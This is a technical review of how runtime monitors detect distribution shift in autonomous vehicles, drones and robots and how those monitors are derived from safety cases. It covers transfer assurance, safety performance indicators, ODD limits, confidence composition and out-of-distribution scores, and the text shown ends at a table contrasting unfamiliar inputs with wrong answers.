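# Runtime monitors for distribution shift in autonomous systems, and how they are justified

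## Why a safety case can stop being true after deployment

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone or a warehouse robot, whose software acts with little or no human supervision. If its failure could injure people, the organisation that builds it usually has to write a safety case, which some industries call an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the safety case the most widely used way of deciding when an autonomous system is safe enough.

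Engineers write the safety case before release, based on what they know about the roads, the weather, the traffic and the machine itself. Any of these can change later. If a camera mount works loose or electric scooters become common in a city, the safety argument can fail even though nobody has changed the software. A runtime monitor is any mechanism, on the vehicle or across a fleet, that checks during operation whether a condition the safety case relies on still holds.

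### Claim, evidence, context and assumption

The authors of a safety case start from a top claim and break it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. They add context, which fixes where and when a claim applies, and assumptions, which they take as true without proving them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a requirement for a car's pedestrian detector that can serve as a claim. With invented entries for the rest, a miniature safety case fits on three lines:

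- Claim: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies the pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions.
- Evidence: the detector met its accuracy target on test images that its developers had kept out of training.
- Context and assumption: the car drives on city streets in daylight, and the pedestrians there resemble those in the test images.

The argument depends on the last line, because the test results support the claim only if the street resembles the test set. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system will fail safely under unforeseen conditions.

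Developers usually write the context down as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which they intend the system to operate. A system can stay inside its ODD and still receive inputs unlike its training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the model may never have learned that sign. A monitor that checks location, rainfall and time of day would miss the rare sign.

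Much of the work on this problem comes from the University of York, where researchers devised AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a machine-learning component's safety case alongside the component itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the last stage, in which engineers log the deployment assumptions that could affect safety if violated, including assumptions about the inputs the model will receive.

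### Forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system encounters in operation and the data on which its developers built and tested it. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x (such as camera images) and correct answers y (such as "pedestrian") changes. Hodge and colleagues' review and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both use this classification.

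In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. The standard driving example is a vision model developed on daytime images and then used at night. A person in the dark is still a pedestrian, but the images differ in contrast and brightness. Faults in the vehicle can also cause covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and degrading sensor mounts alongside rain or fog heavier than the designers planned for.

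Label shift is a change in how often each class appears, p(y), while what each class looks like, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, after a school opens beside a bus route, children, once rare on that street, appear on every trip. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift.

A label shift can damage a safety case without making the model less accurate. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 and an assumed encounter rate of one per ten hours of operation. If that accuracy holds for the object in question, the vehicle misclassifies one about every 77 hours. If encounters rise to one an hour, it misclassifies one about every 8 hours. Assessors therefore have to measure the harm of a shift in the quantity the safety case uses, which here is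 errors per hour of driving.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer. If a government lowers the default speed limit on unsigned city streets from 30 to 20 mph, the camera still delivers the same images, but "30" is now the wrong answer. Because p(x) has not changed, no monitor that examines only inputs can detect the shift. The system needs outside information, such as a map update.

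Real events often involve more than one form of shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK. They list this as a cause of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. It also causes concept shift, because the correct side to drive on differs even if the road is the same.

### Sudden or gradual, harmful or benign

A car's view of the road can degrade within seconds as it enters fog, or over a winter as its lens becomes hazy. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and vehicles, calls for monitoring both sudden and gradual changes. The signs of gradual change it lists include rising model uncertainty and more frequent human interventions, which can indicate shrinking safety margins even when no single event counts as a failure.

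The way people operate a system can drift, just as its data can. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the aviation term "practical drift" for a slow, unnoticed loss of safety margin. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway centreline, with a target of at most one departure off the side of the runway per million taxi operations. To clear the runway faster, operators might tolerate slightly larger deviations from the centreline, and keep doing so because nothing bad happens. A record with no departures is weak evidence of safety at these rates, because if the true rate had risen tenfold, to one in 100,000, an operator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 taxi operations without a departure.

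Most shifts do not matter. In practice distributions change constantly, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe, and the changes are often benign. A harmful shift is one that degrades performance enough to matter for safety. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give this a precise form. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss, meaning its average error on a scale from 0 to 1, under the conditions in which its developers approved it. Let R̄ₜ be the average of its expected losses over all the periods from deployment up to time t. The shift is harmful once

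R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses in advance. Nothing in the statistics supplies ε; it has to come from the safety case.

The averaging suits slow deterioration better than sudden failure. If R₀ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, and the model runs normally for 100 days before its daily loss jumps to 0.15, the average does not cross 0.07 until the 26th day after the jump. A vehicle in a fog bank needs a different definition that uses a much shorter window.

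### Monitors, triggers and their errors

A monitor raises a response trigger, a signal that somebody or something must act, when its criterion is met. Monitors can fail in two ways. A false trigger is a response trigger without a harmful shift. A missed shift is a harmful shift that raises no trigger, or raises one too late for the response to work. A late trigger counts as a miss because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes, detecting an anomaly achieves nothing once safe intervention is no longer feasible.

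Papers in this literature define a false alarm differently. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem of telling whether two datasets come from the same source, and it defines an alarm as false only if nothing has changed. By that definition, a monitor that fires on a new but harmless colour of road surface is correct. Zhang and colleagues count the same alarm as false because the loss never passed the tolerance. Their definition is the right one for a safety case, since a needless stop burdens the operator just as much whether or not the road surface was new.

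How far an engineer can rely on a published guarantee depends on which data it covers. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) present a detector of harmful shift for PFNs, which are pre-trained models for tabular data. They prove a limit on its false alarms, but only for data from the original distribution, so the proof does not cover false alarms caused by benign shifts. In experiments across 14 datasets, the detector had a better trade-off on benign shifts than the 15 other methods they tested. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a different kind of model than a car's vision system.

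An on-board monitor has to act within seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 50 metres to the crossing in 3.6 seconds, and braking takes up part of that time. A fleet monitor gathers evidence from many vehicles over weeks, because some assumptions concern rates that can't be estimated from a single trip. If a car has one encounter per ten hours of driving and drives eight hours a day, it needs more than a month to log thirty encounters. A hundred such cars need three hours, but they need more than a month to log thirty events that are a hundred times rarer.

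Paterson and colleagues make a related distinction between online monitoring, which checks the component against its safety requirements as it runs, and offline monitoring, which covers wider changes that may make the requirements themselves unsuitable. They cite a decision-support tool for prostate cancer whose deployment exposed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed: the tool could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue. A check against the original requirements could easily have passed such a result.

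### From dynamic safety cases to transfer assurance

The idea that a safety case should change along with the system goes back to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), which uses an aviation example. Denney and Pai later described it as the first work to connect safety monitoring to actions that modify the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) develops the idea by attaching a numerical degree of confidence to claims and updating it from safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds. Confidence rises while no threshold is violated and drops promptly when one is. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method in simulation, on a component that detects construction cones.

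According to *CUBICS* (2026), most runtime monitoring still reports only "violated" or "not violated". Practical use lags behind the theory. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work beside people, found few practical applications.

Picardi and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in a process they call transfer assurance, the source of the terms "response trigger" and "monitoring strategy justification". In initial development, engineers build the component and its safety case with AMLAS, then go through the case for conditions whose change would invalidate it (its possible counter-evidence) and create monitors for them. Their monitoring strategy defines what data to monitor, with which sensors, and on what analytical basis a monitor should raise a response trigger. The monitoring strategy justification explains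 why each monitor exists, for whoever later has to assess a trigger. A complete justification would also have to include arguments that the trigger levels are right and that the monitors together are sufficient. A response trigger during operation starts change analysis, in which people assess what the change means for the safety case and decide whether to restrict the system's use, revise the argument or retrain the model. In redevelopment, they retrain the model where necessary, redo only the affected parts of the AMLAS work, and update the monitors and their justification before the system returns to service. The process is a proposal with short worked examples, and Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that no guidance yet exists on some central choices, such as when to gather new data and when to narrow the system's permitted use.

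### Two difficulties

Picardi and colleagues name two main problems for anyone who builds such monitors, one of which is the lack of ground truth, the correct answer for an input. During testing, people have labelled every image, so errors are easy to count. On the road, nobody labels the shape at the kerb as a pedestrian or something else, so the operator cannot calculate the loss that defines a harmful shift. Staff can label a sample of recordings afterwards, but this is slow and expensive, and it helps only to monitor the fleet over time, not a car as it drives. Methods that don't use labels rely on assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Zhang and colleagues consider these assumptions hard to validate, and a shift may well break the calibration too.

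Engineers who lack correct answers can instead compare the inputs with the training data, but images are hard to compare statistically. For a single quantity, such as air temperature, they can compare this month's readings with last year's. One high-definition video frame holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, more than six million, and a change that matters may lie in how thousands of them combine, even if each pixel on its own varies much as before. Rabanser and colleagues warned in 2018 that a standard family of tests loses much of its power to detect a difference as the number of dimensions grows. English and colleagues report in 2026 that existing methods still perform poorly on such data, especially when there are few samples. On one synthetic and three image benchmarks, their own test detects real differences more often than the strongest competing method, by up to 33 percentage points. One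 of those benchmarks, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with 784 values per image, and a high-definition frame has nearly 8,000 times as many.

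## Deriving what to monitor from the safety case

Engineers often choose monitors based on the data a vehicle already records or on their own judgement, which can leave them with many monitors and no argument that the set is sufficient. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the monitors from the safety case instead. The safety case justifies letting the vehicle operate, so they ask which observations would prove it wrong and build monitors for those.

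### From a claim to a trigger

Their procedure uses dialectic argument, in which people write down the case against a claim beside the case for it. The case against a safety argument consists of challenge claims, which would undermine part of the argument if they were true, and counter-evidence, the observations that would support them. A valid challenge defeats the element it targets. A reviewer normally looks for challenges that are true today. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy look for challenges that are false at release but could become true later, and they call the result an operational dialectic argument. An engineer builds one as follows:

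1. Take one element of the safety argument, such as a claim, a piece of evidence or an assumption.
2. Ask what foreseeable event in operation could defeat it.
3. Write the answer as a challenge claim.
4. Name the counter-evidence that would make the challenge claim true.
5. Decide what to monitor in order to notice that counter-evidence, which criterion to judge it by, and what raises the response trigger.

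Their example is the component of a driverless car that detects objects, including pedestrians. The safety case gives this component a safety requirement, SR1, and the fragment's top claim is that the component satisfies it. Test results support the claim, and so does an argument that the developers designed and built the component soundly. The test results count as evidence only if the component passed the relevant tests, the tests were sufficient for the conditions in which the car will drive, and the test platform was similar enough to the real car.

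The steps can be applied to the claim that the test platform is similar to the deployed vehicle. If a garage fits a different camera or processor after release, the earlier test results come from different hardware. The challenge claim is that the vehicle has changed since deployment, and the counter-evidence is a vehicle change report. The monitor is a record of physical changes, the criterion is whether a change may affect the software's performance, and the trigger is a notice that someone has modified the vehicle. This monitor needs no sensor, because Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count office procedures for checking and recording events as runtime monitors.

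The same questions lead to different monitors elsewhere in the argument. The tests stop being sufficient if real driving conditions depart from those the developers predicted, so someone has to watch the camera images. The top claim fails if the component performs worse on the road than SR1 demands, so someone has to count missed pedestrians. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine items of counter-evidence, of which these are five:

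| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in operation | Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the rate in the test results by 10% |
| Observations of the operating context | Camera images from driving inside the ODD | Image properties such as light levels, surfaces and colours | Images fall outside the test distribution |
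| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Update to the detection software | Software version | Any change to the detection software | An unapproved version is running |
| Incident reports | Reports from vehicle operators | Incidents that relate to object detection | Notification of an incident that may be hazardous |

The other four items are modifications to the vehicle, newly found software errors, a camera image that drifts faster than the designers assumed, and a lidar (a laser range sensor) that stops sending output.

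The 10 per cent margin in the first row is meant to give early warning when the detector did comfortably better in tests than SR1 required, as in the example. Suppose, with invented figures, that it missed 0.20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests and that SR1 allows 0.30. The trigger fires once the rate passes 0.22, while the car still meets SR1 and engineers have time to investigate. Whether a 10 per cent rise can be distinguished from chance is a separate statistical question.

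Missed detections are much harder to monitor than a calibration date or a version number, because the car has no ground truth to compare against. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) illustrates this problem with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers might ask for the probability of a missed detection. The specialists who built the detector would then have to propose substitutes, such as the disagreement between several versions of the model, or outside factors known to affect detection, such as the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. Each substitute adds a new assumption to the safety case, namely that it tracks the true miss rate.

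The row on camera images has a similar gap, because an important change may not show up in light levels or colours. An engineer who follows the procedure learns that the safety case needs a monitor for such changes and which claim it protects, but still has to work out how to build it.

### Monitors from context and assumptions

Picardi and colleagues derive monitors from the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications in a safety case. One of their two short examples is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case records this as context, and the test results support no claim about other speakers. The system therefore needs a monitor that detects when a speaker is not an adult. In practice this monitor would probably be another learned classifier, and the safety case would have to cover its errors too.

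The other example is the object classifier from the previous section, whose risk estimate assumes one encounter with a certain class of object per ten hours of operation. Picardi and colleagues propose a monitor that counts how often the classifier predicts that class and raises a trigger if the rate shifts. The count is practical because it needs no ground truth, but it includes the classifier's mistakes, which can outnumber real encounters when the class is rare. If the car passes 1,000 other objects an hour and the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 of them for the rare class, the monitor counts one false encounter an hour, ten times the assumed rate of real ones. If real encounters then doubled, and the classifier recognised 87 per cent of them, the count would rise only from about 1.09 to 1.17 an hour. Engineers would have to compare the count with a baseline of predictions recorded during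 testing, and even then a doubling would be hard to see.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor claims in a similar way, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers link each SPI to a claim in the safety case and treat the claim as violated if the measured quantity crosses its threshold. For example, an SPI can be the number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles.

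A safety performance indicator (SPI) outside its threshold counts against the claim it monitors, but a claim can be false even while its SPI stays within the threshold. For example, a fleet's average miss rate could look normal while the detector missed most people in wheelchairs, because they make up a small share of pedestrians.

Engineers also have to link each threshold to the claim that crossing it would contradict. A miss rate 10 per cent above the test results contradicts the claim that the detector performs on the road as it did in testing, but not the claim that it satisfies SR1, because SR1 allows more misses than the tests found. An engineer who linked the 10 per cent threshold to SR1 would declare the requirement broken while the car still met it.

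In UL 4600, lagging indicators, such as collisions, record harm or failure that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. Picardi and colleagues suggest watching for frequent emergency stops for the same reason. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it strongly recommends that developers compare predictions based on leading indicators with later lagging data, and recalibrate. For example, if emergency stops stay level while collisions rise, the stops are a poor predictor for that fleet.

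The same measurement can be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on the claim being monitored. Picardi and colleagues treat the rate at which a car hands control back to its driver as a precursor of accidents, while Herd, Heinemann and colleagues list the frequency of human interventions among the lagging indicators. Both can be right. An intervention is a leading indicator for a claim about collisions because it comes before a possible collision, but it is a lagging indicator for a claim that the car can drive without help because it is itself a failure to do so.

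Herd and colleagues also sort SPIs by whether they update continuously as the system runs, only after an event such as a software release, or at infrequent reviews. Their example SPI, for a simulated detector of construction cones, updates continuously. In tests the detector had found 95.66 per cent of 2,440 cones, which supported a claim about its performance. During simulated driving, their monitor divides the number of missed cones in each camera frame by the number of cones within a set distance, and records a violation if the ratio exceeds a threshold. This is possible because the simulator supplies the true position of every cone. On a real motorway the same SPI would need a substitute measurement, as would the count of missed pedestrians.

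### Confidence monitors for design-time assumptions

The triggers described so far give a yes-or-no answer. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose that each monitor instead estimate the probability that its assumption still holds. They start from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system always behaves safely. The proof depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and may no longer apply if one of them fails in operation.

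Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor and steers around obstacles. The proof rests on six assumptions:

- State: the vehicle is in a position from which the proof succeeded.
- Dynamics: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
- Pipeline: its errors in measuring the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within a bound.
- Obstacle distance: its error in measuring the distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
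- No misses: it does not overlook an obstacle.
- No false obstacles: it does not report an obstacle that isn't there.

The simplest rule would trust the proof only if all six hold, but some of them are irrelevant at any given moment. When the vehicle reports an obstacle, the assumption about misses drops out. When it reports none, the assumptions about false obstacles and obstacle distance drop out. The proof therefore applies if

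The state, dynamics and pipeline conditions must hold whether or not an obstacle is reported. If no obstacle is reported, there must also be no misses. If an obstacle is reported, the obstacle distance condition must also hold, and there must be no false obstacles.

Irrelevant assumptions should be left out because each one lowers the combined confidence. If six assumptions are independent and each monitor gives 95 per cent confidence in its assumption, the confidence that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. When no obstacle is in view, only four of them matter, and the confidence that those four hold is about 81 per cent. A trigger set to fire below 80 per cent would therefore fire only if the two irrelevant assumptions were included.

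Assumptions are rarely independent. Ruchkin and colleagues note that murky water can spoil the distance measurement and cause false or missed detections at the same time. When assumptions tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that they all hold. If two assumptions each have a 90 per cent chance of holding and always fail together, the chance that both hold is 90 per cent, not 81. The underestimate is conservative, but it makes the monitor trigger needlessly.

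*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), from the same group, tested a simpler version of the idea in 194 runs of an underwater vehicle in a detailed simulator. The vehicle approached a pipeline and had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. In some runs it started from a position the proof did not cover, and in about a third of them a fin could jam and limit the turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and another estimated whether its recent movements matched the model. Together they made 3,880 predictions of whether the vehicle would stay within its limits for the next 30 seconds.

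The assumptions were relevant to safety, since the vehicle stayed within its limits only 6 per cent of the time when they did not hold. Ruchkin and colleagues scored the monitors by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor of the vehicle's state scored 0.80 and the monitor of its movements 0.66. Multiplying their outputs raised the score to only 0.82. A Bayesian method reached 0.92, but it had to be trained on recordings of both monitors' outputs, labelled with whether the assumptions held. In a second simulation, of an underpowered car climbing a hill, multiplication helped more, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 and 0.67 for the single monitors.

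Multiplication also left the underwater monitor overconfident in places. In the worst band of predictions, its estimated probability of safety was 18 percentage points too high on average. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but more than doubled the average error of the estimated probabilities. The researchers proved limits on these errors only for pairs of monitors, and call the extension to three or more mathematically challenging. A road vehicle's safety case has far more than three assumptions, and few of its claims rest on a formal proof.

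The monitor of the vehicle's movements would be useful even without a proof, because it doesn't need a list of possible causes. A jammed fin, a strong current or a fault that no engineer had imagined would make the vehicle depart from its model.

### Challenges that nobody wrote down

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, engineers can write a challenge claim only for an event they foresee, and they start from the elements of a written argument, so they never examine an assumption that nobody recorded. Mistry's *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* (2026) describes the same weakness in NASA's programmes, where a system can meet its documented requirements and still depend on outdated or unexamined premises. Ratiu and colleagues extend the objection to SPIs in general. They write that in an open and changing environment, perhaps no set of SPIs can detect every way a safety case fails,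 and that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to attach an SPI to each.

One reply is to add lagging indicators that catch harm from any cause. The row on incident reports is an example, since an operator can report a near miss without knowing which assumption failed. Ratiu and colleagues want enough lagging SPIs to cover every incident, loss and near miss, and they add "meta-SPIs" to monitor the set of SPIs. One meta-SPI is triggered when a loss occurs without prior warning from any SPI lower in the argument, which means that the set has a gap. Another is triggered when an SPI is violated again before staff have finished analysing the last violation, which means that the organisation can no longer keep up. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated these indicators.

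The drawback of a catch-all is delay. Suppose an unforeseen hazard causes one collision per million miles, and a fleet of 100 cars drives 100 miles per car each day. The first warning will be a collision, after 100 days on average. Near misses shorten the wait only if they are more common than collisions and somebody recognises them.

Periodic review can reveal a gap before anyone is hurt. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect the operator to review all the criteria regularly, including those whose triggers have not fired, and to look for monitors that a new technology, a new law or a changed environment makes possible or necessary. A review works best if it includes people who did not write the original list, since those who did are likely to overlook the same things again.

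Schubert and colleagues bring in such people at the design stage. Their safety engineers work down from the safety requirements, much as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do, while the specialists responsible for each function work up from the ways it can fail. For a camera-based detector, the specialists' list includes glare from direct sunlight, overheating, and dirt or a plastic bag over the lens. A blocked lens doesn't appear in any of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's nine rows, although the monitor on camera images might detect one.

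Engineers can also foresee a problem but describe it too vaguely to monitor. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that some published defeaters (a common name for anything that undermines a safety argument) amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They designed a one-page form for recording which claim a defeater affects, what conditions trigger it, how engineers will monitor or mitigate it, and what risk remains.

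Their sample card is for a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and uses several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that the sensors compensate for one another's errors. The card records that poorly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce shared errors, and it lists glare near the horizon and partial cloud as the conditions to watch for. An engineer can build a monitor from that description. The form does not prevent what Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking, in which a team fills in cards for minor problems and leaves out serious ones to make its safety case look robust.

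### Case studies and machine-generated challenges

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present their example as an illustration, and they wrote its safety-case fragment, challenges and triggers themselves. They did not run the resulting monitors on a moving vehicle. They planned to have independent engineers carry out further case studies and to observe the monitors in operation.

Schubert and colleagues come closest to a practical trial. They applied their process, which uses a safety argument as one of several sources of indicators, in autotech.agil, a German project with about 40 institutions and four prototype vehicles. Before they introduced the process, it was often unclear who had to specify what, and the function specialists often saw requests for information as an extra burden. Defined roles and joint workshops helped. However, the team did not achieve fully traceable records of its design decisions,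 and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy see a traceable link from each monitor to a claim as the main advantage of their method. The process also does not cover thresholds. The project is evidence that a large group can organise the search for indicators, but it did not test whether the resulting monitors catch harmful shifts.

Language models can also be used to look for challenges that engineers overlook. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works on language models and safety arguments for NASA, six of which proposed using the models to generate defeaters. In one study, a model received 58 propositions from an argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider and completely identified more than half of the defeaters people had found. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown the technique to be effective. The human-written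 examples in such studies were small academic cases, and they were older than the models' training data, so a model might have reproduced them from memory.

Current models are much stronger than those available in May 2025, when Graydon and Lehman presented their review, so its conclusion about models' ability may be out of date. Their other question, whether generated challenges add anything to a conventional hazard analysis, applies to any model. Many published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which that analysis should find anyway. A fair test would measure what the generated challenges add and compare the model with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

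Such a test also needs a way to tell good challenges from bad ones. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 machine-generated challenges to the safety arguments for a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each challenge from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it stated a specific flaw, located the flaw in the argument, and explained why it mattered. One challenge was that the cruise control relied on a radar and machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody had analysed. It scored 2 for its reasoning but 0 for location because it named no particular claim.

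The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The highest value was 0.442, for the location of flaws in the cruise-control argument. The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 challenges (56 per cent) on why those flaws mattered, when chance would have produced about 57 per cent agreement. Both experts gave most of the challenges the top score, which makes agreement by chance likely and so lowers kappa.

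Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the scores that the experts shared. It reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84. Such a classifier can apply the experts' standard more consistently than they do, but the standard concerns how well a challenge is written. For monitoring, it matters more whether the challenge later comes true. Researchers could test that by giving engineers and models a safety case that predates a known incident and checking whether either group lists the cause.

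## Judging a single input when the right answer is unknown

An on-board monitor has no ground truth to check the model's answer against, and it must raise any trigger within a fraction of a second, using only one or a few camera frames. It therefore has to measure something that tends to accompany errors. It can compare the driving conditions with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD), score how much an image differs from the training data, estimate the chance that the model's answer is wrong, or compare that answer with other information.

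### Limits on named conditions

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as altitude or light, with limits that engineers wrote down in advance. It needs no access to the model, and a safety assessor can read its rules. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe one that they built at the German Aerospace Center for a future air taxi, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. A camera points down from the aircraft and a neural network marks each person in the image. The monitor accepts the network's output only under these conditions:

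- The aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground.
- It flies no faster than 10 metres per second.
- The camera tilts no more than 10 degrees.
- The aircraft is inside a mapped area of the airfield.

These limits come from the training images and engineering judgement. For example, a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels, and fast flight blurs the picture.

Torens and colleagues tested the monitor on a drone, with mannequins in place of people. On some of the twelve flights, they deliberately broke the limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the images by hand. In all of these, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the ODD, it found 87 per cent of the mannequins, and 96 per cent of its detections were correct.

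The limits clearly exclude conditions in which the network performs badly. It is harder to say whether 50 metres is the right ceiling, because a flight at 80 metres is far above it. The network also missed 13 per cent of the mannequins when every condition was within its limits, and an ODD monitor cannot catch those misses. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot in these tests, so a trigger could not have stopped a landing.

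An ODD monitor detects a covariate shift only if somebody chose to measure the quantity that changed and the vehicle has a sensor for it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) gives a runway detector an ODD that requires clear daylight and no fog. The images came with a record of the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. Other shifts have no obvious sensor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) mentions a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then encounters people in winter clothing.

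### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest ones reduce each image to a few numbers and compare each number with its range in the training data. Torens and colleagues used four: brightness, saturation, entropy (which is low when an image has little contrast) and the share of pixels on edges.

On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Altitude, speed and camera angle were normal, and the images' brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those from the other flights. Only the edge measure showed the blur. It never rose above 0.01 with the tape on, and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights. A detector that used only brightness, saturation and entropy would have missed the fault, even though a person would notice it at a glance.

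More elaborate detectors use the model's own features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image just before it produces an answer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out for a classifier. With the sign arranged so that a larger value means a less familiar input, it is

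d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here e(x) is the list of features for the input x, and μ_c is the average list for training images of class c. The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The monitor calculates the distance from e(x) to each μ_c and raises an alarm if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

The matrix matters because some features vary much more than others. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from its class average by 3 on the first feature scores 3²/1² = 9. An image that differs by 10 on the second scores only 10²/10² = 1, because a difference that large is ordinary for that feature.

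Unlike an ODD monitor, the score does not require anyone to name the change in advance. Tape on the lens, a new kind of vehicle and a failing image sensor could all move the features away from their usual values. But the score cannot reflect a difference that the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

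Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dog crosses in front of a car whose scene-labelling model has no class for dogs. Whether a distance score flags the dog depends on what the model had to learn to recognise cars, people and road signs.

Li and colleagues tried to fix this by using only the most informative features in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best choice of features raised performance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they had to use the unfamiliar images to make that choice, and the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for others, so an engineer can't make the choice without knowing which shift is coming.

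### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose that somebody did build a perfect OOD detector. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it would still be a poor safety monitor, because an input can be unfamiliar while the model is right, or familiar while the model is wrong. Their examples come from a classifier with ten classes, including cats, frogs and ships:

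| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A photograph of a cat with the brightness turned up very high, still labelled "cat" | A picture of a dinosaur, for which the model has no label |

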